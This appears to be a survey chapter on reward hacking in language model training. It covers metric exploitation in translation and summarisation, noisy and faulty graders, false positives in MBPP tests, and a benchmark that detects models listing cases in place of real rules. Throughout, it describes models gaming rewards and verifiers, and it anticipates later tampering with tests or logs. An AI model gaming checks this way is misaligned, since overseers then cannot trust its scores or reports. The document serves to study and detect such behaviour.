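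Most task metrics, such as a pass-or-fail score, the share of tests passed or BLEU, have a maximum, so their scores can't be heavy-tailed and the problem doesn't arise in this form. The danger is greater with unbounded rewards, such as a speed bonus measured as a ratio to a baseline, where a program that exploits the timer might appear a million times faster. Bounded metrics can still be exploited, though. The exploit in the three-output example never scored more than 1.2, yet it came to dominate the policy. The reassuring theorem also assumes that the error is independent of the goal, but in that example the error appeared only on a worthless output. Kwa and colleagues expect real reward models to violate this assumption too, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

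### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

Wang and colleagues propose a single explanation for all these failures, which they call the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. People care about many features of an output, such as its truthfulness, tone and safety. A grader compresses these features into one number, so it gives the same score to very different outputs, as the three median tests did to the correct and stored-answer programs.

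According to the hypothesis, compression creates the blind spots, and optimisation and co-adaptation make them matter. Optimisation pushes the policy into blind spots because high scores are easier to get there than by doing the task well. Co-adaptation occurs when developers revise a grader in response to a policy and then train the policy on the revised grader. This may leave the two with shared blind spots instead of removing them. Wang and colleagues expect exploitation to progress as models improve, from surface features such as length and flattery to invented reasoning, then to exploiting a judge's biases, and finally to tampering with the tests or logs.

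This explanation is plausible, but much of it is hard to test. Compression alone predicts very little, since Wahi points out that a single number can preserve the ranking a task needs, leaving nothing to exploit. The KL-regularised optimum also preserves the ratio between the probabilities of equally scored outputs, so a blind spot in the score doesn't by itself shift the policy towards it. The explanation therefore depends on the claim that exploits are easier to find and more reliably rewarded than real improvements. Testing that would require measuring, before training, how often a model finds each exploit and how reliably the exploit scores, then checking whether the easiest and most reliable ones spread first.

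The hypothesis also implies graders that compress less should be hacked less. This is consistent with the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which the weaker test suite led to more misleading programs. But anyone who thinks better tests give better programs would have predicted the same result without the hypothesis.

The prediction that stronger models will exploit metrics more is less certain, and the older experiments don't support it. Gao's larger policy exploited the proxy no more than the smaller one did, and Rafailov and colleagues found that larger models were less prone to over-optimisation. These results count against a general rule that exploitation grows with capability. But the models had no tests or logs to tamper with, so the results don't settle whether more capable agents exploit more.

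The most distinctive prediction of co-adaptation is that when developers repair a grader and resume training, a new exploit should tend to replace the old one. An experiment could test this by repairing the same grader several times and independently measuring progress toward the goal after each round. If each repair brought the policy closer to the goal and replacement exploits became rarer, that would be evidence against the co-adaptation part of the hypothesis.

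## Translation and summarisation metrics as training targets

Researchers have trained translation and summarisation systems directly on metrics for longer than any other kind of language model. Several teams also asked people to rate outputs from before and after this training, which shows how readers judged the outputs that scored higher.

### How the metrics compute a score

BLEU measures the share of an output's n-grams, which are runs of one to four consecutive words, that also occur in the reference. It takes the geometric mean of the shares for the four lengths and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the reference. A geometric mean is zero whenever one of its terms is zero, which makes BLEU a poor measure of single sentences. For example, if the reference is "the committee rejected the plan", the output "the committee approved the plan" matches four of five words and two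 of four word pairs, but no run of three, so it scores zero. Researchers therefore compute BLEU over a whole test set, and use a smoothed version or a substitute when they need a reward for one sentence.

ROUGE has several versions. ROUGE-1 compares single words, ROUGE-2 compares pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Papers often report an F-score, which combines the share of the reference that the summary covers with the share of the summary that matches the reference, so padding lowers the score.

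BLEURT is a learned metric that compares an output with a reference. According to *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021), its developers started from BERT, a general-purpose language network. They first trained it on synthetic data to predict several automatic scores, including BLEU, and then fine-tuned it on human ratings from the annual WMT translation competitions of 2017 to 2019. COMET is also trained on human ratings, but it takes the source sentence as a third input and builds on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual network.

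### Google's translation system, 2016

In 2016 Google was preparing to replace its phrase-based translation system with a neural network. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, first trained the network by imitation until it stopped improving, then refined it with reinforcement learning, keeping a small imitation term in the objective for stability. Their reward was GLEU, a substitute for BLEU that works on single sentences. It pools all n-grams of one to four words, computes the share of the output's n-grams that match the reference and the share of the reference's that match the output, and takes the smaller. Like BLEU, it compares only the wording. If the reference is "the committee rejected the plan", then "the committee approved the plan" scores 6/14, or 0.43, whereas "the panel turned the proposal down", which has nearly the right meaning,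 scores 2/18, or 0.11.

For English into French, the refinement raised the BLEU score of a combination of eight models from 40.35 to 41.16. Raters fluent in both languages then scored translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6. The average score was 4.46 before the refinement and 4.44 after it. A phrase-based system averaged 3.87, and human translators averaged 4.82.

Wu and colleagues offered three possible explanations. The sample of 500 may have been too small, the BLEU gain of 0.81 may have been too slight for raters to notice, or BLEU may not match what people regard as quality. In their results, the unrefined neural system scored 3.35 BLEU points higher than the phrase-based one and 0.59 higher on the human rating. If ratings rose at the same rate, another 0.81 points of BLEU would add about 0.14 to the rating. A sample of 500 sentences could easily miss a difference of that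 size, so the result can't rule out either of the first two explanations.

Other results in the paper also make the refinement look less useful. For English into German, it gained about 0.4 BLEU points on the development set, but on the test set the average score of a single model fell from 24.67 to 24.60. For English into French, reinforcement learning apparently duplicated some of the benefit of two settings in Google's search procedure, which discourage translations that are too short or that skip part of the source. On the French development set, tuning these settings raised the unrefined model's score from 30.3 to 31.4, but the refined model's only from 32.0 to 32.2.

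Wu and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data because of the human ratings. The new system, trained only by imitation, still made roughly 60 per cent fewer errors than the phrase-based one.

### Summaries written for ROUGE

Google's refinement did no visible harm, but in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) found a case where optimising a metric clearly did. They first trained a model by imitation to summarise CNN and Daily Mail news articles, then continued training it with either ROUGE-L as the only reward or a mixture of that reward and the imitation loss. For 100 articles, five crowd workers rated each summary's readability and relevance from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written it.

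| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE score wrote the least readable summaries. Its summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button opens with two sound sentences and then breaks up into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It scores 50 on ROUGE-1, against 44 for the mixed model's summary and 42 for the imitation model's. The fragments probably raise the score because they contain names and common words that are likely to be in the reference too, and ROUGE counts a matching word whether or not it belongs to a sentence. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

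The mixed loss was

$$L = \gamma L_{\mathrm{RL}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\mathrm{imitation}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9984.$$

The imitation term looks negligible, but $\gamma$ also compensates for the different sizes of the two losses. The term raises the probability of whole human-written summaries, word by word, which makes stray fragments less likely but does not check facts. The mixed model's summary of the same article has proper sentences, but one describes Button as somebody's teammate "in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is not in the article. With a sample of 100 articles, the mixed model's small lead over imitation could be due to chance, but the drop of more than two and a half points in readability under ROUGE alone is unlikely to be.

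*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) compared ROUGE with reward models trained on human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The team used best-of-n selection, which samples n summaries and keeps the one with the highest score, so only the scoring method differed. People then compared the selected summaries with human-written ones. As n grew, the quality of the summaries selected by ROUGE peaked sooner than with the reward models, and at a substantially lower level.

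Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often ROUGE and their labellers agreed on which of two summaries was better. They agreed about 57 per cent of the time on samples from models trained by imitation, but only about 50 per cent of the time, which is chance level, on samples from the model trained on human feedback. That model was not trained on ROUGE, so gaming can't explain the fall. Word overlap probably doesn't capture the differences between good summaries. In terms of the covariance formula from the previous section, ROUGE no longer covaried with quality among these summaries, so optimising it further would not be expected to improve them.

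The reward models did better, still agreeing with labellers about 62 per cent of the time on the same samples. But when labellers edited a summary to make it better and shorter, the larger reward model preferred the edited version 62.6 per cent of the time, compared with 76.4 per cent for people. Optimising hard against an early reward model eventually produced summaries that people liked less than the starting model's.

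### A hotel review for every sentence

Many translation researchers replaced BLEU with metrics fitted to human ratings, which agree better with people. Yan and colleagues tested in 2023 whether such metrics also make good training targets. They took small translation models, trained them by imitation, and then applied minimum risk training with one metric at a time, translating between English and German, Chinese or Finnish in both directions. Besides BLEU, BLEURT and COMET, they included BERTScore, which compares words by their representations in a language network, and BARTScore, which uses the probability that a language model gives to the text. For English into German, these were the changes at the point where the optimised metric peaked:

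| Metric used in training | Change in BLEU | Change in BLEURT | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | −14.8% | +1.7% | +13.4% |
| BLEURT | −100% | +15.0% | −435% |
| BARTScore | −100% | −79.8% | −574% |

A fall of more than 100 per cent means the score went from positive to negative. Training on BLEU is not in the table because it changed nothing, as the imitation-trained model had already reached its best BLEU score.

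The BLEURT-trained model had largely stopped translating. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, it produced the same German text, which says that the hotel's location was excellent and its staff obliging. For another 386, it produced that text with one letter capitalised. Yan and colleagues calculated that the outputs had an entropy of 6.58 bits, about the same as choosing evenly among 96 fixed sentences. Human translations have an entropy of 11.55 bits, the value for 3,003 sentences that are all different.

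The hotel review earns a high BLEURT score against almost any reference. It scores 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you" and 0.90 against the single letter "a". Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal adversarial translation. Training on BARTScore produced them too, and a German-to-English model trained on it often wrote "Mallorca!" over and over. When the training used a variant of BARTScore that measured how probable the reference was given the output, it produced universal suffixes, which could be added to a correct translation without lowering its score.

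Yan and colleagues traced the hotel review to the training data. The English–German corpus contains many hotel reviews with nearly the same wording, such as "The room was clean and comfortable", so the model could already write such sentences easily. BLEURT's own training data came partly from the same corpora, along with a large amount of synthetic text, which may be why it overrates these sentences. They blame BARTScore's design, because a metric based on a language model's probabilities gives higher scores to text that is easy to generate. Both explanations are plausible, but Yan and colleagues inferred them from the data and the outputs, and did not test them directly by removing the hotel reviews and retraining.

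Early in the run, before the collapse, COMET and another learned metric, UniTE, rose together with BLEURT, so the model was improving by those measures. BLEURT peaked after 5,750 steps for English into German but after only 100 for German into English, and none of the three directions into English collapsed. Training in those directions seems not to have produced an exploit before BLEURT stopped rising.

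Two repairs worked. The first, which Paulus also used, was to mix the imitation loss back in. With a weight of 40 to 60 per cent on the metric, BLEURT still rose and the word-based scores held steady. The second was to train on two metrics together. Combining BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET brought the entropy back to 11.55 bits, so the model no longer gave the same answer to different sentences. This can work because an output like the hotel review, which scores well on BLEURT but terribly on COMET, gets a poor combined score.

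Combining metrics does not always prevent gaming, however. If an exploit raises one metric by 0.2 and lowers the other by 0.1, their average still goes up. The results are also weaker evidence of quality than they seem. Training on BLEURT and COMET together raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5 per cent, but COMET was part of the reward, and UniTE builds on the same pre-trained network as COMET. Yan and colleagues found that metrics with a common base network tend to move together. The repairs did prevent the collapse, but no people rated the translations, so it is unclear whether the repaired models translate better than the original.

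### Lower BLEU with no clear loss

Shu and colleagues had also trained on BLEURT two years earlier and reached a much more favourable conclusion, although BLEU alone would have suggested that training made the translations much worse. They translated into English from German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese. BLEU fell for three of the four languages, most of all for Japanese, from 28.81 to 20.75.

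For German, Russian and Japanese, three crowd workers compared each pair of translations from two models, and the majority decided which was better. Across the three languages, they preferred the BLEURT-trained model to the original by 23 per cent to 17 on coverage (how much of the content it kept), with the rest ties. The result was 24 to 22 on adequacy (faithfulness to the meaning) and 21 each on fluency. For Japanese, where BLEU had dropped by eight points, the BLEURT-trained model lost on adequacy by only 26 to 29.

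The sample hardly supports Shu and colleagues' reading of this as a clear sign of better coverage. With 50 comparisons per language, 23 to 17 per cent is about 35 wins to 26, and chance would produce a gap at least that wide roughly three times in ten. Models trained on smoothed BLEU had the widest margin over the original on any question, winning on adequacy by 26 per cent to 16. Crowd workers also judged mostly against the reference translation, because few of them could read the source. It is safer to conclude that BLEU can fall a long way without readers noticing any loss.

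Shu and colleagues examined 40 translations on which BLEURT had risen sharply while BLEU fell. They judged 25 of them better than the original model's, 10 similar and 5 worse, which suggests that many of the changes were improvements. They also found that changing only a rare surname in a translation could move its BLEURT score considerably, a quirk that training could exploit.

The two BLEURT experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Shu and colleagues found no collapse, but they only translated into English, and Yan and colleagues found none in that direction either. The two groups also used different versions of BLEURT and different losses. The gains are hard to compare as percentages. Shu's Russian model improved its BLEURT score by 80 per cent, a figure that is large only because the average started close to zero. The rise from 0.086 to 0.155 is about a seventh of the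 standard deviation of individual sentence scores, so the model was optimised fairly lightly for the metric.

### Preference pairs ranked by a metric

Shu and colleagues used a loss that compared only two of ten candidate translations for each sentence, those with the highest and lowest BLEURT scores. It pushed the translation model's scores for the two apart by a margin that depended on the gap in BLEURT. Researchers later used a similar method with large language models, preference fine-tuning on pairs ranked by a metric.

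A popular loss in translation is contrastive preference optimisation (CPO). It removes the reference model from the DPO loss and adds an imitation term for the winner:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*, first checked whether metrics can rank good translations. Five systems, including GPT-4 and Google Translate, translated 200 English sentences into German and 200 Chinese sentences into English, and one professional linguist per language pair rated all the results from 0 to 100. All the metrics tested agreed only weakly with the linguists, and all but one worked without a reference translation. The team chose the average of two sizes of xCOMET, a successor to COMET. This average had a rank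 correlation with the ratings of 0.33 for translations into German and 0.41 for those from Chinese.

For Chinese, this average picked a translation that the linguist had rated best, or joint best, for 48.7 per cent of the sentences, more than any other metric tested. Always choosing Google Translate would have been right about 57 per cent of the time, because the linguist had put it at the top for 114 of the 200 sentences. For German, where the systems were more evenly matched, the metric beat always choosing any one system. One linguist per language is limited evidence, but the result fits what Stiennon and colleagues saw with ROUGE, which is that metrics become less able to distinguish between candidates as the candidates improve.

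Agrawal and colleagues then built a collection of about 18,000 pairs in 18 translation directions. Up to six systems translated each source text, and the xCOMET average determined the best and worst translations. They fine-tuned TowerInstruct-7B, an open translation model, on these pairs. The table gives its scores for translation out of English, including chrF, which measures overlap in short runs of characters, and MetricX, a learned metric for which lower is better.

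| Training | chrF | COMET | xCOMET-XL | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.25 | 84.32 | 85.32 | 1.78 |
| Imitation of the winners | 53.29 | 84.26 | 85.11 | 1.92 |
| DPO | 49.90 | 84.64 | 86.14 | 1.44 |
| DPO with an imitation term | 52.42 | 84.99 | 86.37 | 1.58 |
| CPO | 52.95 | 85.05 | 86.43 | 1.59 |

Training the model to imitate only the preferred translations did not improve the learned metrics, so the gain came from also training it to avoid the rejected ones. DPO alone improved every learned metric but lowered chrF by more than two points. Adding an imitation term recovered those points, much as it had made the summaries readable again in Paulus et al.'s work.

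The linguists had rated only the candidate systems, not the fine-tuned models, but Agrawal and colleagues used the ratings to test the models indirectly. They checked how often a model gave a higher probability to the translation a linguist had rated best than to the one rated worst. CPO raised this rate from 53.25 to 59.5 per cent. Training the model only to imitate the winners raised it to 58.5 per cent, so most of the improvement did not require the losers. The test also measures the probability a model assigns to existing translations, which may not reflect the quality of the translations it writes.

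### Where the candidates come from

A metric can only rank the candidates it gets, and the choice of candidates turns out to matter a great deal. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, varied it systematically. They fine-tuned ALMA-13B, another open translation model, with CPO on pairs from three sources: the model itself, GPT-4 and the human reference. A version of xCOMET that needs no reference, xCOMET-QE, ranked the candidates. For translation out of English, the results were:

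| Candidates for the pairs | xCOMET-QE | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 91.91 | 49.49 |
| Model, GPT-4 and human reference | 92.75 | 47.69 |
| Model and GPT-4 | 92.44 | 50.67 |
| Model and human reference | 92.22 | 46.82 |
| 50 samples from the model itself | 92.69 | 49.02 |

The learned metric rose and chrF fell with all three sources, but both metrics rose without the human references. This seems odd at first, since chrF measures similarity to human references.

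Ranking the candidates by chrF gave an even odder result. A human reference matches itself perfectly, so it won every comparison. Training on these pairs lowered chrF from 49.49 to 42.50 out of English and from 58.53 to 45.32 into English, although it should have moved the model towards human wording. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues took the references out of the pool, training on chrF raised chrF in both directions. Training the model to imitate the references did far less damage, so the problem lay in the contrast between winner and loser. A likely explanation, which Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did not test, is that when the human translation always wins and the machine translation always loses, the model can reduce its training loss by moving away from anything typical of machine output, including good translations.

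Using the model's own translations as both winner and loser avoids most of the problem, because the two share a style and differ more in quality. It also lets a developer choose how good each should be. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared nine sets of pairs and got the best results when the loser scored about 10 per cent below the model's usual translation and the winner about 5 per cent above it. Very bad losers made training less effective. With the best set, xCOMET-QE reached 92.87 for translation out of English, slightly above the result with GPT-4 and human references, and chrF fell by only 0.4 points. They appear to have picked the best set on the same test data they report, which would inflate its scores a little.

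### When the same metric trains and grades

The gains in these tables are partly gains on the training metric rather than in quality. Translation researchers call this problem metric interference. Once developers have used a metric to tune a model or choose its outputs, a higher score on that metric is weak evidence of quality. This happens even when the model isn't exploiting flaws in the metric. In the earlier example of picking the best of 100 outputs by a noisy score, the winner's score was twice its real value because selection favours outputs whose scores are too high by chance. The same thing happens, to a smaller degree, when a developer uses a metric to filter training data or decide which saved version of a model to keep.

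Evaluating with a different metric from the one used in training helps only if the two make different errors. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained on xCOMET-QE rankings, translation out of English improved by 0.84 points on xCOMET-QE and by 2.43 on CometKiwi. They suspect that the two metrics agree because they were trained on similar data, so the CometKiwi gain is weak evidence that the translations improved. Agrawal and colleagues ranked the pairs by the average of two metrics, and used one of them, xCOMET-XL, to evaluate the results as well. The improvement on MetricX, which they did not use for ranking, is better evidence, though MetricX was also trained on human ratings of translations.

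The same applies to combined metrics. Agrawal averaged a larger and a smaller version of the same metric, which raised the rank correlation with the linguists' judgements only from 0.31 to 0.33 for German and left it at 0.41 for Chinese. Such averaging can reduce random noise, but it will not remove a blind spot that both versions share. Yan and colleagues combined BLEURT and BERTScore, which share a base network but compute their scores in different ways, and that difference was enough to remove the hotel reviews.

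Word-overlap metrics such as BLEU and chrF make very different errors from learned metrics, so they can reveal failures that learned metrics miss. When BLEU fell to zero, something was badly wrong, but a moderate fall is much harder to interpret. The 1.8-point drop in chrF for ALMA-13B could mean that the translations got worse, or that they became freer while keeping the meaning, as may have happened with Shu's Japanese model.

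Agreement between metrics can also mislead. Yan and colleagues cite a study by Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), who used COMET to choose among candidate translations and found that it was insensitive to errors in numbers and names. A model trained on COMET could get a date wrong and lose little of its score, and a second metric with the same weakness would not reveal the error. Somebody who reads both languages has to compare the translations with the source to catch such errors. Neither Agrawal's study nor Gisserot-Boukhlef's had people rate the fine-tuned models' translations in this way, so the gains they report have been shown only on metrics.

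## Graders that accept wrong answers

Developers don't expect a translation metric to be exact, so a careful developer would look for flaws such as COMET's insensitivity to wrong numbers. Test suites and answer checkers also make mistakes, although they seem exact and developers often treat a pass as the truth. Zhang cites a 2026 audit by Rajan of two public collections of programming tasks, in which 25 to 28.5 per cent of the tasks examined accepted at least one wrong solution. Graders also reject correct outputs, an error known as a false negative. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives the example of a checker that compares answers as strings and so rejects $\frac{1}{e^2}-\frac{1}{6}$ if the stored answer is $\frac{6-e^2}{6e^2}$, although the two are equal.

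The damage to training depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether it makes the same errors every time.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Suppose a grader reverses one verdict in five at random. A correct median function then receives an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2. Any single verdict may be wrong, but over thousands of samples the correct functions earn more, so training still favours them. The three median tests from the first section, however, accept the duplicate-dropping program every time, so it earns exactly as much as a correct function no matter how many samples are drawn.

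*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses random errors mathematically. If a grader accepts a share TPR of the correct outputs and a share FPR of the wrong ones, the result of training depends on

$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}.$$

When $J$ is positive, training eliminates the wrong outputs, and the noise mainly affects how long that takes. When $J$ is negative, the wrong outputs become dominant. The grader that reverses one verdict in five has a $J$ of 0.6, so training against it should be slower than training against an error-free grader but reach the same result.

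This argument fails for persistent errors because $J$ changes during training. Suppose half of a model's programs are correct, 15 per cent have a bug that the tests miss, and 35 per cent have a bug that the tests catch. The tests accept every correct program and 30 per cent of the wrong ones, so $J$ starts at 0.7. Training removes only the programs whose bugs the tests catch. If it keeps the rest in the same proportions, as the optimal policy does, 77 per cent of the final programs are correct and 23 per cent are wrong. All the remaining wrong programs pass the tests, so the FPR is now 100 per cent and $J$ is zero.

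*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models separately how often a grader accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects correct ones, then corrects training for both rates. This improved results under both artificial and real grader errors. But a correction based only on average error rates treats all accepted programs alike, so it rewards the incorrect program that drops duplicates as much as a correct one.

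### How much random noise costs

Plesner and colleagues measured how random grading errors affect training. They trained Qwen3 8B, an open model, on MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems with three tests each, and rewarded it for the share of tests passed. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, they reversed every test result for the whole group of samples with a fixed probability. They evaluated the models on 90 other problems with correct test results. Without noise, the average score late in training was 0.890. The score stayed within one percentage point of that with up to 20 per cent of groups reversed and within about two points at 30 per cent, but dropped substantially at 40 per cent.

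GRPO's arithmetic explains this tolerance. Reversing a whole group turns each reward $r$ into $1-r$, which flips the sign of every advantage. If that happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $(1-2p)$ times the correct one. In the earlier group of eight with two passes, a passing program has an advantage of +1.73. With 20 per cent of groups reversed, its average advantage is +1.04, which is smaller but still positive.

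Noise that affects single samples can change which of them looks best, and it seemed to do more harm than noise applied to whole groups. With 10 per cent noise, the final score was 0.883 for reversed groups, 0.863 for reversed samples and 0.852 for reversed individual test results, though the last two figures are averages of only two runs each. The main result is also less certain than it looks, because at 20 per cent noise the 95 per cent interval runs from 2.9 points worse than clean training to 1.8 points better. Plesner and colleagues do not claim a general threshold, although later papers cite their work as showing that training tolerates 15 per cent noise. They also point out that their random reversals don't represent a grader that consistently makes the same mistakes.

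In another experiment, which comes closer to that case, Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a language model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the best score was 0.871, not far below the 0.900 reached with clean training. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's ratings kept rising. This looks like over-optimisation, since a judge's mistakes depend on what a program looks like, and a policy can learn to write programs that the judge overrates. But there was only one run per judge, and they did not establish what the policy had exploited.

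### Errors with a pattern

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, gave a grader specific, repeatable errors. They trained two open models, of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can compute the right answer. With an exact grader, accuracy rose from about 20 to about 90 per cent. The faulty graders had different effects:

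| Error built into the grader | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random reversals at a moderate rate | Slower rise, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower rise, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Much slower rise |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stalls at a lower level |
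| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

False negatives, even extreme ones, mostly delayed learning. When the grader rejected all correct answers in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to get past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Either trick earned a reward only if the answer was also correct, so once a model had learned one, training could improve its arithmetic as usual.

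False positives let a model earn the reward without being right. By about step 50, the grader that accepted near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer. Nearly all samples then earned the same reward, so their advantages were zero and learning stopped. The model kept what it had learned by then, because getting close to the right answer also takes arithmetic.

The two trigger words had such different effects because they led models to answer in different ways. Models rewarded for "Certainly" began with the word and then worked through the sum mostly correctly. Models rewarded for "python" wrote code, which they couldn't run, and made up its output. For the sum above, one of these answers gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. Qwen2.5-Math also writes code that it can't run, but its answers with code were right more often than those without, so whether writing such code helps depends on the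 model and the task.

Egashira and colleagues put a number on this, which they call conditional advantage. They compute each output's advantage using the correct grader, then average it over the set $S_t$ of outputs that contain the trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i).$$

Suppose two of the eight answers in a group are correct, and four contain the trigger, including both correct ones. Then $C$ is (2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58)/4, or about +0.58. If only wrong answers contain the trigger, $C$ is −0.58.

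They then trained the OLMo model on graders with various three-token triggers. Triggers that were common at the start led to collapse if $C$ was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative $C$ usually faded before they did any harm. The rare exploit in the earlier three-output example took over because it scored higher than a correct program. A pass-or-fail grader, by contrast, rewards a trigger no more than a correct answer.

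The grader's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the outcome. Egashira and colleagues changed the grader that accepted near misses so that it accepted only those above the right answer, or only those below it. This grader accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, yet the results were worse, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided reward pushed the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

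### What MBPP's own tests let through

Zhang studied errors already present in a widely used test suite. In his preregistered 400-step experiment, one copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B trained on MBPP's original tests, about three per problem, and the other on MBPP+, which has about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two copies' held-out scores differed by only 0.20 points. The upper 95 per cent confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points Zhang had set before the experiment as the largest gap he would consider harmless.

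A program that passes the original tests but fails MBPP+ may still be correct, because the generated tests have faults too. Some reject correct code, and others use inputs that the problem doesn't allow. Zhang therefore classified all 2,821 falsely rewarded programs from this model under written rules and found real bugs in 47.57 per cent. The figure was 68.84 per cent under the first version of the rules and fell as he found more faults in the tests. The 95 per cent interval for the 47.57 per cent figure is wide, from 36.4 to 60.5, because a few problems produced many of the programs. When he repeated the experiment with two models of about a billion parameters each, the share was 45 per cent for a DeepSeek coding model and 63 per cent for a Llama model. This part of the analysis was exploratory, unlike the held-out comparison.

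Before training, Zhang also ran what he calls a static audit to predict where the original tests would accept wrong programs. He had the untrained model write 16 programs for each problem and graded them with both test suites. A problem's "leakiness" is the share of programs passing the original tests that fail the harder MBPP+ tests. If ten programs pass the original tests and four of those fail MBPP+, the leakiness is 40 per cent.

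The audit predicted false positives well. A problem's leakiness had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of its rewarded programs that were false positives during training. That share was 45.9 per cent on the 77 training problems flagged as leaky and 2.1 per cent on the other 173. Just 18 problems accounted for about half of all false positives. The audit takes few resources but requires a second, better set of tests. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) uses fuzzing, another way to look for defects in graders before training.

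### Selection or learned exploitation

Training can reward wrong programs without making the model any better at getting them accepted. Zhang distinguishes learned exploitation, in which the model gets better at producing whatever the faulty tests accept, from selection, in which the tests let through bugs the model was already writing. Under learned exploitation, wrong programs should make up a growing share of the rewarded programs.

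That share barely changed, averaging 14.5 per cent in the first quarter of training and 15.2 per cent in the last. It was also flat for the Llama model and fell slightly for the DeepSeek one. Zhang then sampled new programs from the untrained models and kept those that passed the original tests but failed MBPP+. For 9 of the 11 persistent errors he examined, the same wrong output was at least as common in these programs as in the trained model's false positives. The policy also did not converge on one exploit, since all 55 programs with confirmed bugs on the problem with the most persistent errors were different.

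These findings fit the theory, since GRPO gives a correct program and a false positive in the same group the same advantage. However, in 12 to 14 per cent of the groups with any passing program, all the passing programs were false positives, so training reinforced only false positives in those groups. False positives could therefore have become more common, but Zhang did not detect any increase, even in a second experiment with 800 steps. The DeepSeek runs in that experiment had enough statistical power to make this result informative, but the Llama runs could easily have missed a rise of four percentage points.

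In the arithmetic experiments, by contrast, false positives increased until the grader accepted nearly every answer. A likely reason for the difference, which neither paper tested, is that writing "Certainly" raises the reward on every sum, while a bug that the tests for one MBPP problem miss is of little use on other problems.

Zhang limits his conclusions to small models, short problems and at most 800 training steps. The small average gap could also hide harm on particular problems. On 47 held-out problems with leaky tests, the Qwen model trained on the original tests finished 1.60 points behind the other Qwen model. But five of those problems accounted for 60 per cent of the gap, and with DeepSeek, the model trained on the original tests finished ahead.

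### Listing the cases instead of stating the rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a shortcut that works on every problem of a given type. Their tasks describe a set of trains, with details such as the colour of each car, and label each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a general rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The usual grader applies the rule to the listed trains and checks that it gives the right labels. As with the stored-answer program, a model can pass without finding any pattern, here by writing "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound" and so on.

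Helff and colleagues developed isomorphic perturbation testing to detect such answers. They grade the model's answer again, unchanged, on a logically equivalent copy of the task in which the trains and cars have new names but the colours and all other attributes stay the same. A rule about red cars still works, while a list that refers to "train 0" fails because no train has that name any more. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second. The test needs only the final answer, so it also works on models whose weights and reasoning are secret. It can't catch a wrong rule that happens to fit the examples, because the rule still fits them after the renaming.

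The benchmark has 1,000 tasks in four levels of difficulty. These are results for the 250 hardest:

| Model | Solved under the renaming check | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

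With the usual grader, GPT-5 nano would appear to solve about 77 per cent of these tasks instead of 3 per cent. With more reasoning, GPT-5 mini found more real rules but also produced more lists.

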